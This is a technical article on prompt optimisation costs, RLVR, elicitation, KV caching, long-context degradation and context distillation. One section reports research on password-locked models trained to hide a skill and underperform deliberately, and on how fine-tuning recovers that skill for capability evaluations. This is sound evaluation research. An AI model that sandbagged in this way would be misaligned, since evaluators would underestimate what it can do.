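In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k usually falls at large k, but dispute what this implies. RLVR typically draws about eight answers to each training problem. If one of them is correct, the success rate is probably around 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model's answers on a few solutions and can make rare solutions to other problems disappear.

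Between the fifth and twentieth epochs of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

Chen and colleagues then changed the training to focus on problems the model rarely or never solved. They also gave less weight to rewards for correct answers.

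| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base, 1 attempt | Changed RLVR, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Ordinary RLVR, 256 attempts | Changed RLVR, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The changed training kept most of the improvement on single attempts without doing worse at 256 attempts, so the loss that Yue and colleagues found isn't inevitable. The table is weaker evidence that RLVR adds ability, because at 256 attempts the changed version clearly beats the base model only on AIME 2025, where ten points equal three of the 30 problems.

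The problems that became solvable are also hard to interpret, because the base model can fail 256 times on a problem it occasionally solves. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise, but no finite number of attempts can show that the base model's success rate was zero.

The model's training before reinforcement learning may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning still improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that the earlier training had left the model little to discover.

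*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a small Qwen3 base model with its RLVR-trained version, token by token, as they write solutions. The two models' first-choice tokens differ at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions and the base model everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. This combination also solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did. Making the base model favour its most likely solutions did not reliably produce the same gain on AIME. Most of the ability therefore seems to have been in the base model already, but using it depended on a few decisions that the base model usually got wrong. A prompt might change some of those decisions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

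Later papers still disagree. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains, unless it gets new solutions from outside. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that RLVR changes which answers the model gives without reshaping how it internally represents arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes a middle position. It argues that RLVR mainly selects among existing solutions where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond the base model's abilities.

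The middle position fits the evidence best, but most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and much larger training runs could give different results. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, is less disputed. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, it raised the score at every number of attempts, so it probably added something the base model lacked.

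### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which skills an ordinary model lacks. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answer like a much weaker model. They knew how well each model performed with the password, so they could measure how much of that performance various kinds of fine-tuning recovered without it.

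Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually worked very well. When the task required a long answer, such as a computer program or a worked mathematics problem, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. The exception was explaining mistakes in code, where a few demonstrations helped but performance stayed well below the level with the password.

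Four demonstration programs are far too few to teach a model to program, so if it programs well after seeing them, the skill must already have been in the weights. A model trained on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also regained its performance in the others, and demonstrations in mathematics could even help recover programming.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they got. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their finding weakens the conclusions such a test can support.

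Reinforcement learning without good demonstrations, using only a score of right or wrong, recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided that the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to start from. A model that never produces a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. The training worked less well in mathematics because the starting answers were so poor.

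These results can't show how prompting compares with fine-tuning, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not design the locks to resist clever prompts, and they consider the models a poor fit for testing prompt-based methods. A locked skill may also be easier to recover than one hidden for some natural reason, because the models had recently practised it. In a test with very small models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to undo as locks added later, though the total was still small.

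### What evaluators can conclude from prompts alone

Organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities face the same uncertainty as the support company, but missing a skill can have much worse consequences. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. It includes tools as well as prompts, because a model's eventual users may have both.

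Evaluators can't try every method of elicitation, so guidelines from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, recommend doing some basic elicitation first, then examining the remaining failures and judging how easily further work could fix each one (METR, 2024). A small change might be enough for an agent that misreads a tool's output, but repeatedly choosing hopeless plans is probably harder to fix.

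METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that this method will overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious. If an agent completes 20 tasks out of 100 and the evaluators decide that 30 of its failures were easily fixable, their estimate rises to as much as 50. At 50, most of the estimate depends on their judgement. They could check that judgement by fixing some of the 30 failures and running those tasks again.

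Even a perfect measurement of capability wouldn't show how a model behaves in practice. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes plans to study propensity, meaning what a system is likely to do rather than what it can do. A single success in 1,000 attempts can establish a capability, but it is weak evidence about what the model will usually do.

Prompting alone can show that a model has a capability, if the successes are genuine and the prompt didn't supply the answer. A failure shows only how the model performed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts tested. If a long search stops finding improvements, a large elicitation gap is less likely but not ruled out, as the greedy version of GEPA showed when it stalled.

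For the error logs, the company can start by sampling 100 answers per log and checking them against the engineers' findings. If a few are correct, the model has some of the skill, and the company can look for prompts that make it more reliable. If none are, an engineer could write full solutions to a handful of logs and, where the provider allows it, fine-tune the model on them. Good results on other logs would suggest that the model already had the skill. Poor results would not prove that it lacked the skill, but they would give the company a much better reason to stop rewriting the prompt.

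## What a long prompt costs on every request

Even after the company stops rewriting the prompt, the model has to process all 10,000 tokens every time a customer writes in, which takes computing power, memory and time. A long prompt can also make the answers worse, because models use long texts less reliably than short ones and fail to follow some instructions when given many.

### Reading the prompt

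A transformer handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens in the prompt and the customer's message in parallel. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time.

Most of the work in prefill is multiplying the tokens' vectors by the weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, or about 140 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters.

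Attention adds to this. Whenever one token reads another, the layer computes a score and then adds a weighted vector to a running total. Each of these steps takes about 2d operations, where d is the length of the vectors in the layer. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token can read only itself and the tokens before it, so a text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs. One layer therefore needs about

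4d · n²/2 = 2n²d operations

Doubling the length of the text doubles the work done with the weights but quadruples the work of attention.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, like Meta's Llama 3 70B. To read the prompt and a 500-token message, it needs 1,470 trillion operations for the weights and 145 trillion for attention. Reading the message alone would take 70 trillion operations, so the prompt makes prefill about 23 times as much work. Attention would take as much work as the weights at about 107,000 tokens, and about nine times as much at a million. The company's prompt is far shorter than either, so the work of reading it grows almost in proportion to its length.

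### The KV cache and the answer

Each attention score is the product of a query vector, computed from the token that is reading, and a key vector, computed from the token it reads. The vectors that the layer averages are called values. Every later token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache takes up

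2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. A head is a part of the attention layer that computes its own attention weights. In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head, to save memory. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads but 8 KV heads, each with a dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, its cache needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 3.3 GB for the 10,000-token prompt. If the heads didn't share keys and values, the cache would need 26 GB.

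This model's weights take up 140 GB, and separate copies of the prompt's cache for 43 customers would take up as much memory again. A server can instead keep one copy for everyone who uses the same prompt. Each customer's message and answer then add about 0.3 GB.

For each token of the answer, the model again does about 2N operations with the weights, and the new token attends to everything before it. The prompt adds about 18% to the operations needed for each token of a 500-token answer. This figure understates the burden, because decoding speed often depends on how quickly the hardware can fetch the weights and the KV cache from memory. Okoshi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation*, note that attending to a prefix (text placed at the start of every request) adds time and memory at every decoding step, in proportion to the prefix's length.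 They replaced this attention with a lookup of results computed in advance. On an 8-billion-parameter model, attention ran 1.36 times as fast with a lookup memory of about 8,000 entries.

### What prompt caching saves

Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the prompt's keys and values don't depend on the customer's message that follows it. With prompt caching, a provider computes them for one request and reuses them for the next. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this would remove about 95% of the prefill computation.

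| Operations, in trillions | No optimised prompt | 10,000-token prompt | The same prompt, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | 70 | 1,615 | 83 |
| Generating 500 tokens | 71 | 84 | 84 |

Prompt caching does not reduce the work of generating the answer, because each new token still attends to the whole prompt. The cached keys and values also still take up memory. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, caching does not change the answer.

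A cache hit, where the provider reuses stored work, requires an exact match. Changing one token can change the keys and values of every token after it, so the provider can reuse the cache only up to the first difference. If the company puts the customer's name or the current time at the top of the prompt, every request misses the cache. Moving that line to the end avoids the problem, provided that the company tells the provider to cache only the text before it. If the company marks that line as part of the text to cache, it pays to store a new copy on every request and never gets a hit.

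Anthropic orders each request as tool definitions, system prompt, then messages, and a change at one level invalidates the cache for everything after it. Editing a tool's description therefore loses the cached system prompt too. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that switching models also causes a cache miss. Different models have different weights, which produce different keys and values.

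The cache also expires, by default five minutes after its last use. The company can pay more for a cache that lasts an hour. It can also send a request in advance that fills the cache without generating an answer, so the first customer of the day doesn't have to wait for the model to process the whole prompt.

### The price of one answer

Suppose the support assistant runs on Claude Opus 5.5. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists this model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing text in the five-minute cache costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20 per million.

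| | Prompt | Customer's message | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimised prompt | – | $0.002 | $0.010 | $0.012 |
| Prompt without caching | $0.040 | $0.002 | $0.010 | $0.052 |
| Request that fills the cache | $0.050 | $0.002 | $0.010 | $0.062 |
| Request that hits the cache | $0.002 | $0.002 | $0.010 | $0.014 |

Without caching, the prompt more than quadruples the price of an answer, but with a cache hit it adds only a sixth. Over a million requests, it adds $40,000 without caching and about $2,000 if nearly all requests hit the cache. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the ordinary input price for a cache hit on Opus 5.5 and a tenth on most of its other models. At the same base prices, an answer with a cache hit on one of those models would cost $0.016 in total.

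Caching costs more than it saves if hits are rare, because storing the prompt costs 25% more than reading it without storing it. At these prices, the five-minute cache pays for itself only if at least 21% of requests hit it. The one-hour cache costs $8 per million tokens to fill and requires a hit rate of at least 51%.

Which cache duration is cheaper depends on how often requests arrive. If customers' messages arrive at random times, one every ten minutes on average, about 61% come more than five minutes after the previous one and miss the five-minute cache. The prompt then costs an average of $0.031 per request, not much less than without caching. With the one-hour cache, almost every request hits the cache and the average falls to $0.0022.

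The same prices apply while the company searches for a better prompt. When GEPA tests a new prompt on 50 validation requests, the prompt costs about $0.15 in total if the first request runs alone and the other 49 follow. If all 50 start at once, the prompt costs $2.50, because the cache becomes available only after the first response begins and none of them can read the prompt from it.

Because cache hits are cheap, a short prompt can cost more than a long one. Text chosen for each request, such as Medprompt's examples or retrieved passages, differs between customers, so the company usually pays the full input price for it. On Opus 5.5, 500 tokens of newly chosen text cost as much as 10,000 tokens of cached prompt. Choosing examples for each request might still give better answers, but replacing a 10,000-token fixed prompt with 1,000 tokens of retrieved text would double the cost of that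 part of the input if the fixed prompt is nearly always read from the cache.

The answer makes up $0.010 of the $0.014, so a prompt's effect on answer length can change the cost more than the prompt's own length does. An instruction that makes replies 100 tokens longer adds $0.002 per request, as much as reading the whole cached prompt. Optimisation can make outputs shorter or longer. GEPA's prompt for MATH-500 shortened them by about a third, while an optimised deep-research agent used 32% more tokens.

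### Finding information in a long text

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early experiment on long inputs, gave models a set of documents and a question that one of the documents answered. Models were most accurate when that document was at the beginning or end of the set, and noticeably less accurate when it was in the middle.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several later tests that made the search harder. RULER (2024) tested 17 models on finding several facts, following chains of references and combining information. All the models supposedly handled at least 32,000 tokens, but only half performed satisfactorily at that length. NoLiMa (2025) used questions that shared no wording with the relevant fact, so models had to recognise a connection in meaning. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 69.7%, from 99.3% on short inputs, and 11 of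 the 13 models fell below half their short-input accuracy.

These figures are out of date for plain recall. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on facts about 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated the facts, so no model could have learned them in training. Recall stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. Beyond that point, accuracy could depend heavily on the layout of the text, with one model's accuracy at 128,000 tokens differing by 48 percentage points between its best and worst layouts. No layout was best for every model.

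When Eliav asked about facts that weren't in the text, the models never invented an answer in 5,760 attempts. Near the limit of what they could handle, they instead refused to answer as many as 79% to 90% of questions. A company would notice refusals much sooner than invented refund terms. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but its results suggest that a current model can usually find a fact in a 10,000-token prompt.

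### When finding the information isn't the problem

A model can find the right passage and still use it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by taking short problems and inserting irrelevant essays between the information at the start and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word.

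Du and colleagues padded multiple-choice problems with essays to make inputs of 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. On a task that asked for the sum of three numbers from a list of 50, Llama's accuracy dropped by 48%.

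They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the information and the question. The only remaining difference from the short problem was that the question's tokens were thousands of positions later. Masking requires access to the attention layers, so they could do this only with the two open models. They tested commercial models with blank spaces instead.

| Change in accuracy with 30,000 filler tokens, in points | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
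|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

The table leaves out Claude's figures because two of Claude's four rows are identical and may contain a copying error. The drop under masking can't come from distraction or from sharing attention among more tokens. Du and colleagues connect it with earlier work that attributes such drops to models seeing some positions more often than others in training. If that is right, a model trained on more long texts should lose less, which would fit the much smaller losses of GPT-4o and Gemini.

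The support assistant's case is a little different, because the customer's message comes directly after the prompt. Du and colleagues also tested this arrangement by putting 30,000 blank spaces in front of the whole problem. Llama lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%, so length can hurt performance even when everything relevant is together at the end. With a current model and only 10,000 tokens, the loss is probably a few points or less, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment on such a model.

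Unlike blank spaces, a real prompt can also mislead the model. Some models applied the wrong hint when Yu and colleagues gave them all 90, and the assistant could similarly follow the worked example for a monthly plan when the customer has an annual one.

A model can recover some of the lost accuracy by reciting the relevant passages before it answers. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the passages, then gave it only the copy and the question in a fresh request. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose by 5.6 points without filler, so prompt length doesn't explain all of the improvement. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions from RULER. For the support assistant, copying out 500 tokens would add $0.010 to the cost of each answer, five times what it costs to read the cached prompt.

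### Following many instructions at once

An optimiser that fixes one failure after another tends to add instructions, and models follow a smaller share of them as the number grows. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with the IFScale benchmark, in which a model writes a business report that must include 10 to 500 given words. Each word is one instruction, and a program can check whether the report includes it.

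When the prompt listed 500 words to include, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Kutomanov reports that accuracy declined differently across models as the number of words grew. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost accuracy fastest at the beginning. When the list was long, most errors were omissions.

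Models have improved since then. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeats the test with models from 2026. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, and no independent group seems to have confirmed its result. Including a given word is also one of the easier instructions to follow. In Harada and colleagues' *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o on its own included required keywords 98% of the time, but it wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time and met the strictest character-count instruction only 62% of the time.

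Eliav used a more varied set of rules, including word counts, forbidden words and exact opening lines. With 80 rules, none of the five models produced an answer that followed all of them, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them from one place to the other helped two models and hurt two others.

This result looks worse than it is, because an answer with a single mistake counts as a failure. If a model follows each of k rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pᵏ. For 80 rules, that is 20% when p = 0.98 and under 2% when p = 0.95. Harada and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 15 kinds of instruction, one at a time, and its success rates have a geometric mean of about 90%. At that rate, it would follow all ten instructions in a list of ten in only about a third of its answers, even if combining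 them made none of them harder.

Combining rules seems to make them harder to follow. Kutomanov measured the effect with rules that were as alike as possible. The model had to copy meaningless text and replace certain words according to a list. Each rule had one correct outcome, and no rule affected another. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When it had to replace every word, the number fell to 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current models, but they show the decline when all the rules are equally difficult.

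Kutomanov also reviews an experiment that separates the effect of the number of items from that of the length of the text. Models read a stream of new values for several named quantities, then had to give the latest value of each. With the length held fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two quantities but right less than 5% of the time with 46. So shortening a prompt without reducing the number of rules may not be enough to prevent errors.

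These tests are harder than the support assistant's work in one respect, because all 80 of Eliav's rules apply to every answer, while most of the assistant's instructions apply only to certain customers. But the model still has to work out which ones apply. AgentIF, a benchmark Kutomanov describes, uses long instructions from real applications, including conditional ones. The best model tested in 2025 followed every instruction in fewer than 30% of cases.

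A judge model may miss instructions that an answer didn't follow. In Harada and colleagues' work, a program found that 21.3% of answers followed all ten instructions, but a judge model put the figure at 65.7%. If the support company relies on a judge like this, it could keep adding rules that the assistant doesn't follow and still see good grades. The company should use a program to check instructions that are simple enough, such as a maximum length or a required link.

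### Position and conflict among instructions

An instruction's position in the list also affects how often models follow it, and the effect varies by model. In IFScale, when there were few instructions, models made about as many errors early in the list as late in it. With 150 to 200 instructions, they broke the later ones noticeably more often. At the highest numbers the difference disappeared because errors had spread over the whole list. Kutomanov describes a smaller experiment in which GPT-4 favoured words early in the list, while Llama 3 8B favoured later ones.

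Repeating instructions can help when they are far from the end of the input. In one benchmark, a model answers questions about images over 20 turns of conversation, and the user adds requirements along the way. Averaged over three models, the share of requirements followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised that share by 22.3 points on average. For the support assistant, repeating 200 tokens of the most important rules after the customer's message would cost $0.0008 per request. Caching wouldn't reduce this cost, because the repeated text comes after the part that varies, but the cost is low enough to make the idea worth testing.

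Repetition doesn't help when instructions contradict each other. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that models followed a smaller share of instructions as lists grew to as many as ten, and that tension between the instructions was an important reason. The support prompt might tell the assistant to keep replies under 100 words and also to explain every step of a refund, and a model that can follow either instruction often can't follow both.

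The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of instructions. Ten instructions form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. If one pair in a hundred conflicts, a list of 50 contains about 12 conflicts, while a list of ten will often contain none. An optimiser that adds one instruction at a time is likely to introduce conflicts, because it writes each instruction in response to a few failures and tests it on a small batch that may not include a case where it conflicts with an older one.

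Each cause needs a different fix, and a company can test for each one separately. To test for conflict, it can remove one of two opposing instructions and see whether the assistant starts following the other. To test for position, it can move an instruction without rewording it. To test for length, it can add or remove text that contains no instructions. Shortening the prompt may improve the answers, but it can change all three at once, so the company can't tell which problem it had.

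### Optimised prompts can be short

Automatic optimisation can produce short prompts. *GEPA* reports that its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, and that higher-scoring optimisers tended to produce shorter prompts. GEPA writes only instructions, while MIPROv2 also adds demonstrations, each of which can be very long if the task involves several documents or steps.

Demonstrations don't always justify their length. *GEPA* also ran MIPROv2 without them on GPT-4.1 Mini, and the average score was 57.14, against 58.67 with them. Demonstrations raised the HotpotQA score from 38.00 to 58.00 but lowered scores on the other five tasks by about 2 points on average. GEPA reached 69.00 on HotpotQA by explaining what the second document search was for, so the demonstrations were probably making up for a missing explanation that takes far less text.

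Cutting a prompt may not improve it, even though shorter prompts are linked to higher scores, because the optimisers also differ in many other ways. GEPA's prompts are shorter than MIPROv2's but much longer than the prompts the search started from, and some keep growing, as the one for the command-line tasks did. GEPA's score measures only the quality of the answers, so the search doesn't penalise a useless extra paragraph unless it makes the answers measurably worse.

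Formatting also makes a prompt longer. Eliav found that text with headings, tables and other formatting used 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text with the same content. No model followed instructions more reliably when they were written in Markdown, a common format for headings and lists. The company could therefore try plain text before cutting any content from its prompt.

Shortening the support assistant's prompt by a factor of 9.2, to about 1,090 tokens, would cut the price of an answer from $0.052 to about $0.016 without caching, but only from $0.014 to about $0.012 with a cache hit. For a company whose requests nearly always hit the cache, the better reason to shorten the prompt is that the assistant may follow it more reliably.

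Whether the longer prompt is worth its price depends on how many answers it improves. Suppose it raises the share of customers who get a correct answer from 60%, with no optimised prompt, to 70%. That is ten more correct answers per 100 requests. With cache hits, those 100 requests cost $0.20 more, or 2 cents for each additional correct answer. Without caching they cost $4 more, or 40 cents each. Either is probably cheaper than having an employee answer, though with enough requests, training the prompt's effect into the weights may be cheaper still.

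## Shortening a prompt or training it into the weights

The company can keep the effect of its 10,000-token prompt without keeping the full text. It can delete some words, replace the text with a smaller set of vectors, or train the model to behave as if the prompt were still there.

### Deleting tokens

LLMLingua-2 scores each token of a text and deletes those that seem to carry little information. The result reads like a telegram, but it is still text, so it can be sent to a model through any API.

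Zhong, Wu and colleagues measured what such deletion loses in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026). They asked Qwen3 4B questions about passages from six reading datasets and scored the answers by F1, which is high when an answer contains the words of the reference answer and few others. The average score was 50.4 with the full passages, 32.9 when LLMLingua-2 had cut them to a quarter of their length, and 16.8 with no passage. Deletion lost about half of what the passages contributed. Milder deletion can help when a document is too long for the model. On some long documents, Charakorn and colleagues got better answers from a compressed text than from one with the end cut off.

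Instructions may be more fragile than passages, because deleting "not" or "annual" can reverse a refund rule.

### Learned vectors and smaller caches

A few trained vectors can also replace a long text. Gisting trains "gist" tokens to replace a task instruction, and Cartridges trains a small KV cache to replace a long document. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods typically shrink a text by a factor of 15 to 30. At a factor of 20, the support prompt would take up as much cache as 500 tokens. Like other soft prompts, these vectors don't work through an API.

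Other methods keep only part of the ordinary KV cache. In Zhong and colleagues' cost comparison, SnapKV kept 256 of 2,048 tokens and averaged 39.4 F1. It selects tokens based on the question, so it has to process the whole text again for every new question. KVzip selects tokens once for all questions. Okoshi and colleagues tested KVzip on prompts full of worked examples, and in most settings using fewer examples worked better than compressing the cache.

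Okoshi and colleagues' lookup method stores the prompt's contribution to attention as a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors and the total of the weights in that average. The server computes both in advance for a few thousand representative queries, then uses the closest match when a customer sends a message. The method requires no training, and the longest build took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

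The gains are uneven. On questions about basketball trades, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.2% without the 20,000-token rulebook and 24.1% with it. A lookup memory with 4,000 entries scored 25.5%, but memories with 1,000 or 16,000 entries scored 19.4%, lower than the model without the rulebook. The rulebook adds so little here that we can't tell from this test how faithfully the memory replaces it.

### Context distillation

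Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with it. The teacher is the fixed model q with the prompt p in front of each request x. The student s usually starts as a copy of the same model and sees only the request. Training changes the student's weights to minimise

average over x of KL( q(· | p, x) ‖ s(· | x) )

Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the prompted model provides the target.

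In the older version of the method, the teacher answers many requests and the student learns to reproduce those answers token by token. During training, the student only continues text that the teacher wrote, but once deployed it continues its own text, including its mistakes. If it opens a reply by promising a refund that the rules forbid, it has seen few examples of how to recover, because the prompted teacher almost never makes that mistake.

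On-policy distillation has the student write the answers during training. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, applied this to prompts under the name OPCD. The student answers a request without the prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt, the request and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training minimises

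average over x and y of (1/T) · Σ_t KL( s(· | x, y_<t) ‖ q(· | p, x, y_<t) ), where y is drawn from s(y | x)

Here T is the length of the answer and y_<t is the part before token t. If the student has promised a refund, the teacher's probabilities now show how the prompted model would continue from there.

OPCD also swaps the two sides of the divergence, replacing the forward KL of the first formula with the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over the teacher's answers, so it heavily penalises a student that never gives an answer the teacher often gives. The reverse KL averages over the student's answers and heavily penalises a student that gives answers the teacher avoids.

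The difference matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose a customer asks for a refund after the deadline. The prompted teacher usually offers store credit or passes the case to staff, but a small student can learn only one of two imperfect policies.

| | Store credit | Pass to staff | Promise a refund | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 49% | 49% | 2% | – | – |
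| Spread-out student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Focused student | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that wrongly promises a refund a third of the time, because that student covers both of the teacher's usual answers. Reverse KL is lower for the student that nearly always offers store credit. The company would prefer this second student, although its answers are less varied.

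### How well OPCD works

Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts that another optimiser, MetaSPO, had written, one for medical questions and one for recognising harmful text. They also distilled lessons, up to 16,384 tokens long, that models had written after attempting mathematics problems and two puzzle games.

| Accuracy (%) | No prompt | Prompt in context | Distilled from the teacher's answers | OPCD |
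|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmful text, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful text, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Harmful text, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
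| Frozen Lake game, Qwen3 1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban game, Qwen3 4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

OPCD beat the prompt in every row, which is surprising because it imitates the prompted model, and a perfect copy would only tie with it. Ye and colleagues point out that the student trained on problems the prompted model never saw. For the mathematics and games, they also saved the student every two steps during 50 steps of training and reported the version with the highest test accuracy. With 128 test games, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so picking the best of about 25 versions could account for much of the lead in the last two rows. The results are good evidence that OPCD can replace these prompts, but weaker evidence that it improves on them.

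The training did little damage to other skills. On IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, the OPCD students for mathematics and games lost between 0.4 and 0.6 points, while students trained on the teacher's answers lost up to 1.9. Keeping the teacher fixed was important, as accuracy on Sokoban reached only 18.8% when its weights changed along with the student's.

Distillation can also pass a prompt's benefit to a smaller model that can't use the prompt itself. Adding Qwen3 8B's mathematics lessons to the prompts of smaller Qwen3 models could lower their accuracy, but training them to imitate Qwen3 8B with the lessons in its prompt raised it.

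### Writing an adapter in one pass

Context distillation needs a new training run for every text. Charakorn and colleagues' Doc-to-LoRA does most of that work in a single run beforehand. It trains a separate network, called a hypernetwork, on about 3.2 million texts to predict the LoRA matrices that distillation would produce. For a new document, the hypernetwork takes the fixed model's internal activations as input and outputs two thin matrices, B and A, for each layer. The model then uses W + α · B · A in place of its matrix W, where α sets the strength of the change.

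On questions that combine facts from several long documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% of the score the model got with the text in its prompt, and took about 0.2 seconds per text. Ordinary distillation on 25 generated questions reached 75% and took almost eight minutes. On two other sets of long documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached only about half of the score the model got with the text in its prompt, far below the result on short passages.

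Turning a prompt into an adapter can also interfere with unrelated questions. When the hypernetwork did this with the sentence "You are a useful assistant.", the model scored 0.096 on questions about other topics, against 0.201 with the same sentence in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to produce adapters for questions about the text it was given, because all its training questions were of that kind. A system prompt, however, has to work with whatever customers ask.

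Zhong and colleagues' generator, CLIK, produces the matrices for all layers together so that the matrices can depend on one another. A variant, CLIK-B, generates only the part that varies most between texts. They compared CLIK and CLIK-B with the alternatives and with a retrained Doc-to-LoRA.

| Qwen3 4B, costs for a text of 2,048 tokens | Average F1 | Stored per text | Added delay for another question |
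|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, cached | 50.4 | 288 MiB | 3.7 ms |
| SnapKV | 39.4 | 36 MiB | 185.9 ms |
| LLMLingua-2, a quarter of the length | 32.9 | under 0.01 MiB | 46.1 ms |
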